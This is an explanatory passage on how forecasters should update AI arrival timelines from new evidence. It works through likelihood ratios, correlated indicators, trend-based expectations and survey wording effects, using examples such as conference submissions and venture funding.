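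A striking capability result might be three times as likely in the fast scenario. Observing one would then raise the odds to 2:1 and the probability to 67%.

| Starting probability | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.25 | Ratio of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| 23% | 23% | 27% | 47% |
| 40% | 40% | 45% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 92% |

The second row starts from the average probability that Murphy and colleagues' experts gave to a "rapid" scenario for 2030.

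Forecasters' adjustments can be larger than the update for submissions, which had a ratio of 1.25. In August, Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project thought his model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, and lowered it to 60% to allow for things missing from the model. That divides the odds by about 1.6. He also lowered a chance of nearly 90% by 2035 to 80%, which divides the odds by about 2.3. The second adjustment is larger in odds because ten percentage points represent more evidence near 90% than near 50%.

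The median date can exaggerate a small update. Suppose that arrival is equally likely at any time from 2027 to 2032 in the fast scenario, and from 2032 to 2062 in the slow one. With 40% on the fast scenario, the median date is the start of 2037. With 45%, it is late 2034. Weak evidence has moved the median by more than two years, because each year in the mid-2030s has only about a 2% chance of being the arrival year. The change in probability better describes what the forecaster has learned.

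Sarma and colleagues report that question wording can also change the estimated date of advanced AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A shift of a year or two between surveys is therefore hard to attribute to new evidence unless the questions are identical.

### The cause of the rise

The ratio of 1.25 can come from two possible causes of a rise in submissions. AI writing tools might be equally likely in both scenarios to triple submissions without much extra research, while real growth in research might be more likely to triple them in the fast scenario.

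| Cause of the tripling | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Ratio | New probability of the fast scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing tools | 15% | 15% | 1 | 40% |
| Growth in research | 10% | 5% | 2 | 57% |
| Cause unknown | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 45% |

The probability goes back to 40% if the forecaster learns that writing tools explain the rise, and increases to 57% if the cause is growth in research. An author-by-author breakdown of ICLR's submissions would therefore be more useful for a timeline than a more exact total.

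If submissions don't triple, the forecast should fall from 40% to 38.5%, because that outcome has a probability of 75% in the fast scenario and 80% in the slow one, a ratio of 0.94. Before the count is known, the forecaster puts the chance of tripling at 22%. The weighted average of the two possible forecasts is 0.22 × 45.5% + 0.78 × 38.5%, which equals the starting value of 40%.

Under Bayes' rule, the possible rises and falls in a forecast, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. Someone with a forecast of 40% who would raise it to 45% after a tripling and leave it unchanged otherwise expects it to rise on average, so it should already be above 40%.

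### Counting one cause three times

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent within each scenario. Suppose submissions, attendance and venture funding all jump, and each jump has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.95, which raises the forecast from 40% to 57%. But one popular product could attract authors, conference visitors and investors, so the jumps may not be independent.

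For example, suppose a boom in interest has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in the fast scenario and a 1 in 3 chance in the slow one. Each indicator has an 80% chance of jumping during a boom and a 20% chance otherwise. Any one indicator then has a 50% chance of jumping in the fast scenario and a 40% chance in the slow one, which is again a ratio of 1.25.

| Indicators that jump | Forecast if treated as independent | Forecast if one boom drives them |
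| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 57% | 50% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% |

In the last column, extra indicators only make the forecaster more certain that there is a boom. Even if the forecaster were certain, the ratio would be only 1.5 (1/2 divided by 1/3), so the forecast can't go above 50%. The forecaster who treats ten indicators as independent gets 86% from the same facts.

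Capability evidence can overlap too. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August after extrapolations of time horizons, coding uplift and revenue "independently" gave almost the same date. But all three extrapolations use the same underlying model, and he chose the inputs for each. A better coding agent would also raise all three measures. The forecasters acknowledge they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly chose them before looking at the results.

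Kokotajlo made only a small adjustment, which seems about right. He also moved his date one month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*, but that comparison includes coding uplift, so it isn't entirely separate evidence.

Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement between surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models strengthens the case for earlier dates. But survey respondents and market bettors have seen the same new AI models and often the same published forecasts. Agreement between the three methods is therefore some evidence for earlier dates, but weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

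### Checks before updating

A forecaster can avoid many of these errors by writing down an expected value before the figure comes out. If NeurIPS attendance grows at its 2019–2025 average rate, it will be about 29,700 in 2026. Attendance has grown by 6% to 34% a year since 2022, so a total between about 28,000 and 35,000 would be unremarkable. A total far outside that range would be surprising, but the first explanation to consider would be the conference's move to three cities.

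People can also decide in advance how a new figure would change their forecast. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict if they saw certain hypothetical results. In January 2026, AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast the year's benchmark scores, company revenues, coding uplift and public opinion. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing events that would prompt a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help.

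Apparently good news can lead a forecaster to predict a later date if they had expected better. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author lowered his chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and progress was merely good.

The expected value should come from the trend rather than last year's figure, and known distortions should be removed. The table applies both steps to three of the largest rises of 2026.

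| Figure | Compared with a year earlier | Compared with trend | After allowing for a distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR submissions, provisional | 3.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times, if authors went from two attempts per paper to four |
| AI venture funding, nine months | 2.8 times | 2.0 times | 1.1 times, without OpenAI and Anthropic |
| ICML attendance | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.0 times, using ICLR and CVPR instead |

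The trend for submissions assumes another year of 68% growth, which would have brought them to about 32,800. Authors probably didn't double their attempts in one year, so 1.2 is a low estimate. The trend for funding is the 39% yearly growth from 2022 to 2025, which includes earlier money for OpenAI and Anthropic. Combined attendance at ICLR and CVPR grew by 8%, close to the usual 10%. The adjusted numbers are rough, but a forecaster who started from "everything tripled" would be responding mostly to changes with ordinary explanations.

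It also helps to ask what the opposite result would have meant. AI Futures Project did this in April when considering the views of company researchers. If nobody at the AI companies had expected Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that it would arrive by then, so the expectation of some researchers that it will is slight evidence in favour.

Many people treat a record quarter for venture funding as a sign of rapid AI progress, but attribute a bad quarter to nervous investors. If a fall in funding wouldn't have made them expect slower progress, the record shouldn't have made them expect faster progress.

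Experts disagree about how to interpret such evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes some panellists who attribute high valuations and rapid data centre construction to a bubble, and others who expect better AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff. The first group would probably give another funding record a ratio close to 1, or below 1 if they expect a crash to interrupt research. The second group could reasonably give it a ratio above 1.

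A new figure can also make a forecaster less certain. On AI Futures Project's blog, a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the range of dates for Automated Coder. The reply was that it should on average, but that evidence for a later date might widen the range, because it would spread the probability over more distant years, when computing power and the number of researchers are likely to be growing more slowly.
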